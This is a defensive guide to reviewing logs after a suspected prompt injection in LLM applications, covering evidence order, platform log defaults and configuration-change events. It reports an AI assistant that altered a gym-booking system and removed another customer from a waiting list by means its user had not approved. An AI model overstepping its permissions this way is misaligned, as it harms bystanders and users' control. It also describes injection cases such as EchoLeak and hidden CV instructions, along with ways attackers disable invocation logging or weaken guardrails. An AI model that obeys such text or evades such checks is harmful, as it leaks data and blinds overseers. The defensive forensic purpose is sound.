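# Reviewing logs after a suspected prompt injection: access, configuration and API usage

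## What is a prompt injection, and what traces can it leave?

A prompt injection is text that makes a large language model (LLM) follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022. The usual target is an LLM application, which is the whole product built around the model, including its prompts, data sources, tools and permissions. Examples include customer-service chatbots, assistants that summarise a user's email, and "agents" that book appointments or run code on someone's behalf. When an organisation suspects a prompt injection, its investigators check the application's logs, which are records of the software's activity. Logs may show who signed in, what text reached the model, which files the application opened and where data went afterwards.

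Security staff have to plan for such investigations because no complete defence exists. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Fogel called the problem architectural and warned that it has become more serious because models now have tools, so an injection that would once have produced a bad answer can set off a chain of real actions.

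### How the model receives its instructions

When a user of an LLM application types a question, the model receives more than that question. The application starts with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, such as "answer only questions about our products". It adds the user's request and, in many products, content it has just fetched, such as a web page, an email or a few paragraphs from a company database. It then joins all of this into one long sequence of tokens, the units of text (often fragments of words) in which providers count and bill a model's input and output. The model writes its response by repeatedly predicting the next token.

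Older software can keep commands and data apart. A website can send a customer's name to a database as a parameter, for example, and the database engine will never run it as a command, even if the customer typed one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token and don't distinguish data from instructions internally.

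Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping retrieved content in delimiters, attaching role labels such as "user" or "tool output", and adding plain-language warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices that don't create a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) links prompt injection to models' confusion about who is speaking. The researchers put identical passages under different role labels and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. In a conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, even after the researchers had relabelled the whole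 conversation as user input. The researchers also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data. The success rate rose from 2% among the attempts that confused the model least about who was speaking to 70% among those that confused it most. A log entry that lists a passage as "tool output" therefore shows how the application labelled the passage, but is no evidence that the model treated it as data rather than instructions.

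### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. For example, a shop's help assistant might have a system prompt that limits it to questions about orders, and a visitor might tell it to forget that rule and write a poem about the sea. If the assistant writes the poem, the injection has worked, and the visitor's own messages contain the full injection.

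An indirect injection is hidden in content that the model reads while doing another task. David C describes a recruiting system that asks a model to score each candidate's CV. One candidate adds a hidden instruction to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary document, and the candidate never accesses the system. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) also describes demonstrations in which researchers hid instructions in PDFs, video transcripts and images. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that the technique may work without direct input from the user.

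Where a reviewer should look depends on whether the injection was direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the hostile text is in the input of the account that typed it. In an indirect one, the account normally belongs to a victim who made a reasonable request, so a search through what users typed will miss the hostile text.

### The path of one request

Suppose the recruiting system can also send email. A recruiter signs in and receives an access token, a temporary credential that lets its holder act as a user or service. The recruiter asks the system to score one CV. The application fetches the document, sends the assembled text to the model and receives a response. That response may contain a tool call, which is a request by the model to run a function, such as searching files or sending email. The application runs the function, because the model cannot run anything itself.

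| Step | Log that may record it | Trace of an injection in the CV |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter signs in | Access log: who signed in or sent a request, from where, and with what result | Probably none |
| Application retrieves the CV | Retrieval log or database query log | The name of the CV, among other documents |
| Application calls the model | Invocation log: the prompts sent to a model and the responses it returned | The hidden text in the prompt; a strange score in the response |
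| Model requests a tool call | Application's tool log; audit log: a platform's record of API calls, with caller, action, time and outcome | An invitation email that the recruiter never requested |
| Data leaves the network | Mail, proxy or firewall log | An unfamiliar recipient or web address |

Programs send each other requests through an application programming interface (API). AWS CloudTrail, a widely used audit log, records such requests on Amazon's cloud. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends capturing much the same stages, along with the identity behind every action and a trace identifier, a label shared by all records that belong to one request. Without that label, a reviewer has to match an email to a prompt by time and account, which is slow and sometimes ambiguous.

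Many organisations will find that some of these logs are missing. In slides on preparing for AI incidents, AWS (2026) lists prompt and response logs and agent traces among the evidence that its customers lack, and warns, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man says that without records of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, it can be hard to prove what data was accessed or how the system was manipulated.

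Many applications also run guardrails, which are filters or rules that check what goes into or comes out of the model. A guardrail may leave its own record when it blocks something. Guardrails are part of an LLM application's model configuration, which also includes the system prompt, model choice, inference settings (such as how much randomness the output may have), tool list, data sources and logging settings. Anyone who edits the configuration can affect every later request, and the edit will not appear in any conversation. Any trace of it is likely to be in an audit log.

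### Why the actions look authorised

A model has no login of its own. When the application runs a tool call, it presents either the user's access token or the credentials of a service identity, which is an account used by software instead of a person (commonly a cloud role, service account or integration). A tool call triggered by hidden text in a CV carries the same credentials as one the recruiter requested. If the call is to send an email, the mail system confirms that the recruiting application has permission and sends the message.

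Security engineers have long called this pattern a "confused deputy", meaning a program with privileges that uses them for someone who has none. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers the language model an "inherently confusable" one and concludes that an injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the application's tools.

Two demonstrations in OWASP's guide show how little intrusion a prompt injection requires. In the first, known as EchoLeak, a crafted email could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to send sensitive data from its context to an outside address through a link. Microsoft patched the flaw, and no customer suffered a breach. In the second, a web page with hidden instructions got Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to collect the user's email address from a site where the user was already signed in and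 send it elsewhere. The agent used the user's existing session, without a software bug or a stolen password.

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that when an attacker talks a chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network traffic shows "just another API call with a 200 response code", the standard web code for success. Preventive controls can also miss these attacks. Fogel told the Infosecurity Europe audience that in some attacks, lists of pre-approved commands had helped the attacker because they already included the commands the agent needed.

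An audit log can therefore show that the caller had permission without showing whether the recruiter wanted the email sent. To determine that, a reviewer needs to see both the request and the action. Sometimes the log alone offers a clue, because an attacker who does not know the application's limits will often cause the model to attempt things it is not permitted to do. David C suggests watching for failed tool and API calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

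### Explanations that a reviewer must tell apart

Hostile text in a log proves at most that someone attempted an injection. When Google scanned snapshots of the public web for prompt injections in 2026, it found an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, what remained after filtering included harmless pranks, search-engine tricks, helpful guidance for AI agents and attempts to keep agents away, as well as some malicious attacks.

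Even a genuine attack may fail. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. Most of the models obeyed the plain version of that command in 0–2% of runs, though one did so in 26%. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that the same prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, so repeating it later will not settle whether it worked the first time.

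A successful injection can also do no more than distort an answer. CoSAI cites a case study in which text planted in an academic manuscript biased a model's review towards acceptance, and another in which an altered web page led a model to recommend a fictional product. The recruiting example is similar if its only effect is an inflated score. In these cases no tool runs and no file is sent out, so the audit log and the network logs look normal, and the evidence is only in the retrieved document and the model's response. Any harm comes later, when a person relies on the answer.

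An injection is more serious when it uses the application's permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cyber agency, gives the example of phishing emails that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Such an attack should leave traces outside the conversation, such as a tool call, an API call or a connection to an outside address. The software developer Simon Willison has named three conditions that make this kind of attack especially dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Checking for these conditions is a reasonable first step in judging how bad an incident could be, but it can't rule one out, since Fogel cautions that researchers have already made attacks work with only two.

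Stolen credentials can cause similar damage without any injection, which is why CoSAI includes the Capital One breach among its case studies. In that breach, which involved no language model, the attacker exploited a weakness in a web application firewall, obtained temporary credentials from the cloud platform's metadata service and copied about 30 gigabytes from storage. Someone who steals the API key for an LLM application can likewise send requests directly to the model or the data store, and a reviewer who searches prompts for hidden instructions will not find the cause. An attack can also combine the two, with an injection exposing the credentials. OWASP describes MathGPT, a prototype that wrote and ran code to solve mathematics problems, where an injected prompt made the program print a secret API key. Anyone with that key could then have used the API without another injection.

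Finally, a suspected prompt injection may involve no attacker. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had believed it. In August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia altered a gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which would look much like sabotage in an audit log. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant was doing what its user had asked, but by means the user had not approved.

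This innocent explanation is the hardest to distinguish from an indirect injection, because the mechanism can be identical, with the model mistaking data for a command. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) attributes many real failures to harmless text that happens to resemble an instruction, such as a to-do note, a formatting hint or a system message left in a summary. Only the writer's intention differs, and a reviewer has to infer it from the wording, the placement (such as whether the text was hidden from human readers) and who stood to gain.

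### What usually raises the suspicion

Most reviews begin with a vague sign of trouble rather than the discovery of hidden text. A user may complain that the assistant gave a bizarre reply or mentioned a file it should not know about. OWASP associates reliance on user complaints with the least mature detection programmes, but CoSAI still recommends having channels for them and for vendor alerts. An odd output is weak evidence by itself because, as Microsoft notes, a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow.

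Filter alerts are more specific. One of OWASP's sample rules fires when a single network address fails more than 50 content checks in ten minutes. Meghnagi and colleagues regard a burst of refusals followed by successful requests as a classic sign that someone is bypassing the guardrails. If no successful requests follow, the burst is more consistent with a failed attempt or an overly strict filter.

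The first sign of a problem is sometimes a jump in text tokens or computing costs. The jump may come from a stolen key, an attacker scraping the model's answers, or an agent stuck in a loop, which OWASP warns can happen with or without an injection. It is hard to interpret without a baseline, the normal range of a measurement for a given user, service and time.

Teams will be under pressure to act on the first signal before they know the cause. Containment, the steps that stop further harm, may mean disabling a tool, revoking a credential or clearing an assistant's stored memory. Clearing that memory can also erase the injected text, so CoSAI advises teams to take forensic copies first.

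## Which logs should be secured first, and what do they record?

An investigator should copy records in the order they are likely to disappear. Some of an agent's working state may last only an hour, while a cloud platform may keep its audit log for months. A team that starts with the log it knows best can therefore lose the injected text before copying it.

| Order | Record | What it holds | How a team can lose it |
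|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent memory and session state | Notes the agent carries between tasks, the current conversation, temporary files | The session expires, or a responder resets the agent |
| 2 | Gateway and application logs | Requests as the application received and forwarded them, errors, guardrail decisions | Log rotation, the automatic deletion of old entries to make room for new ones |
| 3 | Invocation logs | Prompts and responses | A short retention period, often chosen for privacy |
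| 4 | Tool and retrieval records | Functions run, documents fetched | Log rotation, or a later edit to the document itself |
| 5 | Audit logs | API calls, including changes to settings | A fixed expiry date, usually months away |
| 6 | Sign-in logs | Accounts, addresses, results | A fixed expiry date |
| 7 | Network logs | Destinations and amounts of data | Log rotation |

The gateway in the second row is a service that passes requests between applications and models. The order is only a default, because log retention depends on each organisation's settings. For example, if a firewall overwrites its logs every few days, the team should copy them on the first day.

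Session state varies most in how long it is kept. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a feature called message threads, which holds the conversation, system prompt and tools in memory and never writes them to durable storage. Anthropic deletes them no more than one hour after the thread's last use. Data in its code-execution containers can last up to 30 days, and transcripts from its managed agents remain until the customer deletes them. An investigator therefore needs to know which features the application used before deciding how urgently to copy the data.

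For agents, OWASP's *Input threats* recommends preserving action logs, memory, chains of tool calls, messages between agents and snapshots of the context window, which is all the text available to the model at one moment. It also recommends logging each write to memory, with its source, writer and time. If the recruiting agent saved the CV's hidden instruction as a note on Monday and acted on it on Thursday, Thursday's prompt might contain only the note. The log of Monday's write would show the reviewer that the note came from the CV.

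The documents themselves also need copying, because a log entry with the CV's file name is of little use if the candidate has since uploaded a clean version. Many applications store documents in a vector database, which represents text as lists of numbers so that the application can search by meaning. CoSAI includes the state of that database among the evidence to preserve.

### Copies before containment

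CoSAI advises taking forensic copies first. This matters most for an assistant with memory, because CoSAI's containment steps include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. CoSAI also asks teams to maintain a chain of custody, a record of who has held each piece of evidence.

Microsoft recommends "Containment before investigation", with a goal of reducing active harm within the first hour. This appears to be the opposite advice, but Microsoft also recommends investigating in parallel, and many containment steps destroy no evidence. For example, disabling the recruiting agent's email tool stops further invitations and should leave its memory intact, so the team can copy the memory before resetting it.

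Speed matters because, as OWASP warns, a compromised agent may continue to act while people assess the alert. OWASP advises teams to contain the agent from outside, by revoking credentials or isolating the session, so that containment works even if the agent doesn't cooperate. If shutting down the whole system is the only way to stop serious harm, the team should probably do so and record what evidence was lost.

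OWASP also recommends a forensic hold, an order to suspend log rotation and other routine deletion. A hold protects records the team has not yet copied, so it is worth placing early, even if the identity and infrastructure teams make the copies later.

A copy is more useful if the team can show that nobody has changed it. Teams usually compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and sign it. OWASP recommends that each signature cover the input, the output and the processing context, such as the model version and parameters. Because a model can give different outputs for the same input, a signature over the response alone proves little. An independent time-stamping service can also prevent whoever holds the signing key from backdating a record.

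Copied logs still contain any hostile text from the originals, so an AI assistant asked to summarise them will read that text. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools and suggests running these tools in isolated environments.

### The fields that a useful record contains

Log entries should contain the details that an investigation needs. CoSAI lists the attributes that an LLM application should record for each event. The table applies the main ones to the recruiting example.

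| Field | Question it answers | What it could show about the CV |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which person or service identity acted? | The recruiter's account, or only the application's cloud role |
| Prompt text | What did the model receive? | The hidden instruction, if the log holds the whole assembled prompt |
| Completion text | What did the model return? | An inflated score and a request to send an email |
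| Model name and version | Which model produced the response? | Whether the application used the approved model |
| Text tokens | How much text went in and came out? | An input far longer than the visible CV |
| Retrieved documents | What did the application fetch? | The CV's identifier, among other files |
| Tool calls | Which functions did the model request? | An email the recruiter never asked for |
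| Trace identifier | Which records belong to the same request? | The link between the CV, the prompt and the email |

Every entry also needs a timestamp. CoSAI's list includes response time, a confidence score and measures of drift (gradual change in the model's inputs or outputs), but these are more useful for spotting a change in the system than for reconstructing one request.

The prompt field causes the most trouble in practice. Some developers log only what the user typed. In the recruiting example, that log would contain "score this CV" but not the injection, which was in the text the application added afterwards. CoSAI considers it essential that investigators can retrieve the system prompt, the user's prompt and any other parameters. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests recording the version of the system prompt so that a reviewer knows which rules applied at the time.

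A tool's name is also not enough, because an entry such as "send email: success" doesn't show who received the email. OWASP recommends recording the arguments (or a hash or summary of them), the identity that made the call, the target and whether a person approved it. The Isle of Man centre also recommends recording the result and the size of the data returned, which helps a reviewer estimate how much information the agent could have obtained, and where the application used the model's output, such as on a web page or in a database query.

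Some agents produce a written account of their reasoning, which OWASP includes among the things to log. Reviewers can use it to find where the stated plan differs from the actual tool calls. But the account is model output, and OWASP cautions that it may not reflect the computation inside the model, so reviewers should give more weight to the recorded inputs and actions.

### Checking for forgotten records

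AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* divides an investigation into seven parts: access, infrastructure changes, AI changes, data store changes, invocation, private data and agency. The team should be able to name at least one record it has secured for each part. This check helps catch omissions, because someone who suspects a prompt injection may look only at the prompts.

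The invocation log is the main source for the prompts, files and responses. Database or file-access logs are usually needed to establish what confidential information the application could reach and whether anyone read or altered it. Tool records and the audit log should show actions the application took, such as sending email or starting computing services. AWS notes that the audit log will list the AI service, for example bedrock.amazonaws.com, as the source address and client name for these actions. A reviewer who filters out the cloud provider's own addresses as harmless background would therefore remove the evidence.

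The other parts concern the system around the conversation. Access covers who could reach the application and the cloud account. AWS notes that an attacker who uses a public-facing application may never enter the AWS account directly, in which case GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, will not detect the attack. The application's own sign-in log is then the record to secure. Infrastructure changes affect servers, databases and websites. CloudTrail records those made through the cloud platform, but changes inside a server's operating system are recorded only if the customer has set up additional logging. AI changes include edits to models, code, guardrails and logging settings, while data store changes affect knowledge bases, agents, plugins and training data.

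AWS illustrates the method with an imaginary attacker who finds credentials in a public code repository. The attacker requests access to more models, removes the guardrails and uploads false information to the application's knowledge base. A search of users' conversations would not reveal these steps. The responders in the example also cannot see what the attacker asked the models, because invocation logging was off.

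### What the platforms keep by default

#### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service that gives customers access to models from several companies. Its audit log, CloudTrail, is on by default. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, it records the caller, time, network address and model for ordinary model calls. The sample entry for such a call contains neither the prompt nor the response. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, the free history covers 90 days and is separate for each region. To keep a longer record, a customer has to create a "trail" that delivers the events to storage.

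Prompts and responses go into a separate invocation log, which is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Once a customer turns it on, each entry includes the request, the response, token counts and the identity that made the call. That identity may be the application's cloud role, in which case every recruiter appears under one name unless the application adds its own label to the request.

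Even with invocation logging on, the log entries may not contain everything an investigator needs. Bedrock stores images, and any request or response body over 100 KB, in separate objects and leaves a reference in the log entry. A long CV could easily exceed that limit, so the team has to copy the objects as well as the log. The customer also chooses which types of content to record (text, image, embedding or video) and may have left one out.

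CloudTrail records calls to Bedrock agents, searches of a knowledge base and guardrail checks only if the customer has enabled logging for these "data events", which costs extra. A guardrail event shows what kind of content the filter detected and whether it intervened, but if several guardrails checked the same text, the event does not identify which one made each finding.

The available logs also depend on the endpoint, the web address to which an application sends its requests. Bedrock's bedrock-mantle endpoint accepts requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's software kits. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classifies even model calls there as data events, and invocation logging does not cover the endpoint. With default settings, Bedrock therefore keeps neither a CloudTrail record of a model call made through this endpoint nor an invocation log of its text. If the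 customer has enabled data events, a search for Bedrock's usual source name will still miss those events because this endpoint uses a different one. Reviewers should ask the developers which endpoint the application calls before they search.

Tool requests can also go unrecorded. AgentCore, a Bedrock service for running agents, has a gateway for these requests, but CloudTrail does not log them by default, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway*. If a customer turns on logging, the entries redact the contents of requests and responses, according to AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*. Both guides describe a preview release, so a team should test what its own version records.

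#### Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure

Microsoft 365 Copilot gives investigators more to start with. If an organisation has auditing on, Microsoft logs Copilot interactions without further setup. Each record identifies the user, the time, the application and the files, emails or other resources that Copilot accessed. It can also include the model's name and version, any plugins and the sensitivity label on a file. If Copilot searched the public web, the plugin field contains "BingWebSearch", so web pages are a possible source of the hostile text.

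Two fields concern injection directly. XPIADetected, named after Microsoft's term "cross prompt injection attack", marks a resource in which Microsoft's systems detected an indirect injection. The flag is attached to a particular file or message, so a reviewer can go straight to the suspicious content. JailbreakDetected marks a user's prompt as an attempt to get around the model's rules. TechInformed, reporting on an investigator's playbook that Microsoft published in June 2026, says a true value is a potential signal and does not confirm an attack.

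Microsoft (2026) describes its AI records as "metadata-first", meaning they begin with identity, time and resources. TechInformed reports that the audit log does not hold the full text of prompts and responses. Investigators who need that text must use eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal searches, or DSPM for AI, a data-security product.

Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default, depending on the organisation's licence and settings. The premium version of its audit service keeps Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra records for a year, and customers can set retention of up to ten years. The record of someone opening a SharePoint file may therefore outlast the Copilot record showing why it was opened. Microsoft keeps audit records for other companies' AI applications for 180 days and requires pay-as-you-go billing for them.

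For applications built on Azure, the TechInformed playbook sends investigators to two tables in Sentinel, Microsoft's log-analysis product. One holds security alerts, including alerts about credentials in a model's response and jailbreak attempts that the content filter detected or blocked. The other holds operations such as changes to deployments and the listing of keys. Neither table replaces a transcript, so the team should find out early whether the application saved its own prompts.

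#### Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI

Customers of Anthropic's API cannot rely on Anthropic to have a copy of the conversation. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for deleting inputs and outputs. *API and data retention* says that Anthropic does not retain them by default, except for "Covered Models", including Claude Fable 5.2, which require 30 days of retention. Anthropic introduced that requirement on 9 June 2026. The two pages differ, but under either one the ordinary record may be gone after a month. Anthropic may keep conversations that its safety systems flag for up to two years. The activity feed in its Compliance API goes back six years.

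The records may be held by a company other than the model's maker. Google is the data processor for the Claude models that it manages on Google Cloud, and its retention terms apply to them. Anthropic is the processor for the Claude models that Anthropic manages there. Teams that use Google's own models or OpenAI's API should check the product's current documentation to see whether the platform records each call, whether it keeps the text, how long it keeps the record and the text, and whether the customer can retrieve them.

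### Personal data in prompts

Prompt logs contain whatever people type and whatever the application fetches. In the recruiting example, this includes the names, addresses and work histories of every candidate. AWS accepts that some organisations will leave invocation logging off for privacy or legal reasons, since storing prompts gives them more sensitive data to protect.

Microsoft warns that when a system logs little, deletes records early and anonymises its inputs, investigators have less evidence of what the user was shown, which data the model used and how the attack worked. It advises organisations to settle the conflict between privacy and logging before an incident.

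A common compromise is to mask sensitive data, which AWS's CloudWatch log service can do automatically. This would usually leave an injected instruction readable, but a rule that hides every email address would also hide the address an attacker sent the data to. It is safer to mask the text for ordinary readers and let a few named investigators see the original.

The Isle of Man centre suggests that organisations that cannot store full prompts could keep a hash of each prompt with the time, user and model. A reviewer who already has a suspect prompt can hash it and look for a match, but cannot read an unknown prompt from its hash. Changing one character also changes the hash, so only an identical prompt will match. Hashing each retrieved document separately would help with indirect injection, because the assembled prompt mixes the document with other text and its hash will rarely match anything.

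Organisations can also keep the full text and restrict who reads it. AWS recommends giving each person access only to the logs their job requires. Microsoft's arrangement for Copilot has a similar effect, since an analyst can review the audit records without opening the conversations.

Separate retention periods reduce the amount of stored text further. A company might keep full prompts for 30 days and metadata for a year, with a forensic hold to stop deletion once someone suspects an attack. But if nobody notices an injection for two months, the full prompts from the attack will already have been deleted. The law may also limit the choice. OWASP notes that companies are expected to keep some records for several years under the EU's AI Act and its financial-resilience regulation, DORA. CoSAI recommends setting retention goals when designing the system. Those goals should also cover forensic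 copies, because a copied prompt log contains the same personal data as the original.

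## Has anyone read or changed the model's configuration?

An attacker who can edit an LLM application's settings can do harm without sending the model a prompt. Reviewers therefore have to check requests to management interfaces (the web consoles and APIs that administrators use to set up the application) as well as prompts. On Amazon Bedrock, CloudTrail records most of these requests by default, so reviewers can often check them even if invocation logging was off.

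AWS classes such requests as "management events", along with ordinary model calls. A search for all management events could return thousands of model calls and only three configuration changes, so searching for specific event names is better. The main ones appear in AWS's *Security Playbook for Responding to Amazon Bedrock Security Events* (2024) and in automated search rules such as *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* (2026) from Elastic, which sells log-analysis software.

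| Part of the configuration | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (an agent's "instructions") | GetAgent | UpdateAgent, PrepareAgent, UpdateAgentAlias |
| Guardrails | ListGuardrails, GetGuardrail | UpdateGuardrail, DeleteGuardrail, PutEnforcedGuardrailConfiguration, DeleteEnforcedGuardrailConfiguration |
| Model access | ListFoundationModels, GetFoundationModelAvailability | PutFoundationModelEntitlement, PutUseCaseForModelAccess |
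| Tools and connectors | ListAgentActionGroups | CreateAgentActionGroup, UpdateAgentActionGroup |
| Data sources | ListKnowledgeBases, GetDataSource | CreateDataSource, UpdateDataSource, StartIngestionJob, DeleteKnowledgeBase |
| Logging | GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration | PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration, DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration |

The readOnly field in CloudTrail entries does not reliably separate reads from changes. The playbook lists InvokeModel, the ordinary model call, as read-only, but a sample entry in AWS's current documentation has readOnly set to false for the same call.

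### What a read can show

A read changes nothing, but it can disclose a lot. GetAgent returns an agent's instructions, and GetGuardrail returns the topics and words that a filter blocks, which would help someone write a prompt to get past it. (An attacker can also try to get the system prompt by asking the model for it, which leaves traces in the invocation log instead.)

Most reads are innocent. According to AWS, opening the main Bedrock page in the console is enough to log GetFoundationModelAvailability, and opening the pages for base and custom models logs ListFoundationModels and ListCustomModels. A curious employee can leave the same entries as an intruder exploring the account. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Security* treats repeated listing of models as a sign of reconnaissance. That is a more useful sign than a single call, but an inventory script could produce the same pattern.

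The configuration read most worth investigating is a call that checks whether logging is on. *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* (Nuth, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed in November 2025. The intruder found AWS credentials in a public storage bucket and became an administrator in under ten minutes. They also called GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration, confirmed that logging was off and then used models from several companies at the victim's expense.

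Nuth recommends treating any such call as a strong sign of an attack. That seems too strict, because compliance tools have to read the same setting to warn customers about disabled logging. Nuth's employer, Tenable, sells such tools. A call from a compliance scanner's usual role at its usual hour is probably routine. The same call from a developer's key, followed within minutes by requests to models the developer has never used, needs an urgent explanation.

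### What a change to each part allows

#### System prompt

In the recruiting example, an attacker could add a line to the system prompt telling the agent to favour candidates from one agency, or to obey any request it finds in a CV. The second edit would make later indirect injections much easier, and the recruiters would see no difference in the application.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* (2026) explains that an UpdateAgent call does not take effect until someone calls PrepareAgent, so an edit with no later PrepareAgent may never have reached users. An attacker can also change which version users reach without editing the one the team regards as current. Applications usually call an agent through an alias, a fixed name that points to one version, and the attacker can point the alias at another.

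Elastic advises reviewers to read the new instructions in the CloudTrail entry. A harmless edit in a test account is worth making first, to see whether the entry contains the full text. If it doesn't, reviewers will have to retrieve the live instructions and compare them with an approved copy.

#### Guardrails

A deleted guardrail is easy to spot from the DeleteGuardrail event, but UpdateGuardrail appears whether someone tightened or loosened the filter. To find a weakened guardrail, the reviewer has to compare the new settings with the old ones and look for missing topics, words or rules on sensitive information. The two "enforced" events deserve particular care because they concern guardrails that an organisation imposes centrally on its applications.

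An application can also stop using a guardrail without anyone changing the guardrail itself. On Bedrock, an application can name a guardrail in each request to the model. If a developer or an attacker removes that name from the code, CloudTrail records no change because the guardrail is still intact. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* searches the invocation log for users who make more than five calls with no guardrail identifier.

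Some applications never had a guardrail, so the reviewer should look for a change from the application's normal practice. An enforced guardrail may also have checked a request that didn't specify one. AWS says that in this case the guardrail event contains the word ENFORCED instead of an identifier, provided the customer has turned on data events.

#### Model access

Enabling a new model lets the account's users send requests to it. AWS suggests that an intruder may do this to use the models at the victim's expense. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Access Enabled or Entitlement Granted* points out that the same log events appear when a team adopts a new model.

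An attacker could also replace the model. The rule catalogue detection.fyi includes a search for models imported from outside the organisation, because an attacker might have trained a hidden flaw into them. Another rule covers reserved model capacity, which an intruder can add to run up a large bill or delete to slow down a live application.

#### Tools and connectors

In Bedrock, an "action group" is a set of tools that connects an agent to an API or to a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on demand. If an attacker adds a tool or redirects an existing one, the agent may send data to the attacker's program during normal work. The reviewer should confirm who owns each function and then check the function's change history, because an attacker can edit the function's code without changing the action group.

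Connectors to email or file storage often have their own logs. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends recording when someone enables a connector, widens its permissions or creates a new service account for it. These changes may do more harm than adding a new tool. For example, a recruiting agent that could read only one folder of CVs might gain access to the whole personnel drive.

detection.fyi lists a detection rule for PutResourcePolicy, a call that can give an outside account access to an agent, knowledge base or custom model. An intruder could use it to keep access after the team has revoked a stolen key.

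#### Data sources

An attacker who controls a data source can plant an indirect injection that reaches every user whose question retrieves it. UpdateDataSource can point a knowledge base at a different store of documents, and StartIngestionJob loads documents into the knowledge base. Companies also routinely make both calls when they update their policies or product information.

By default, CloudTrail doesn't record when someone adds documents directly to a Bedrock knowledge base or deletes them from it. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* considers this the main way to poison a knowledge base, and warns that without Bedrock data events, its rule will detect changes to settings but miss these changes to documents. If the knowledge base draws on a storage bucket, an attacker can also upload a file there and wait for the next scheduled load. The storage log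 records that upload, but the customer has to turn on that log separately.

### Disabled or redirected logging

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* assigns a risk score of 73 to alerts about logging changes, compared with 47 for a deleted or weakened guardrail. The score is higher because one call can disable every detection rule that relies on prompts and responses.

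DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration stops the invocation log. PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration appears whether a customer is turning logging on for the first time, moving it to a new location or sending it somewhere the security team does not watch. The reviewer should check that the organisation owns the storage bucket or log group named in the request. The reviewer should also check which types of content the new setting covers, because logging will still appear to be on if someone has dropped text and kept images.

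AWS notes that the setting applies to one region at a time. A company might log every prompt in Ireland while an intruder uses models in Ohio, so the team needs to check each region where the account can run models.

If the change was unauthorised, the team should record exactly when the gap began and ended. CloudTrail will still list calls to Bedrock's ordinary endpoint during the gap. For streamed responses, AWS also records a second event with the number of text tokens. The reviewer can use that number to estimate how much text passed through the model, but not to recover the text itself.

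If logs were redirected to an attacker's bucket, that is a separate data breach. Elastic advises treating everything sent there as exposed, which in the recruiting example would include whole CVs. It also recommends checking for similar interference with CloudTrail and GuardDuty. After restoring the setting, the team should confirm that new entries are arriving, because delivery can fail even when the setting is correct.

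### Equivalent events on Azure

Microsoft Azure records comparable changes in its Activity Log. The log records Microsoft.CognitiveServices/accounts/deployments/write when someone creates or changes a model deployment. For content filters, the equivalents of UpdateGuardrail and DeleteGuardrail end in raiPolicies/write and raiPolicies/delete. A deployment's settings also determine which filter it uses, so someone can replace a strict filter with a weak one without editing either filter.

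To find changes to logging settings, a reviewer should search the Activity Log for Microsoft.Insights/diagnosticSettings/write and the matching delete operation. The log leaves out ordinary reads, so it will not usually show someone looking through the settings before a change. It does record when someone retrieves the API keys for a model service, as an operation ending in listKeys/action.

The Activity Log covers Azure resources. It does not cover a system prompt that developers keep in their own code or database.

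### Telling an attack from maintenance

Engineers routinely adjust prompts, filters and tools, and Elastic notes that some deployment systems make the same calls on every release. No single check will separate this routine activity from an attack, but several together usually narrow the possible explanations.

| Check | Consistent with maintenance | Needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|
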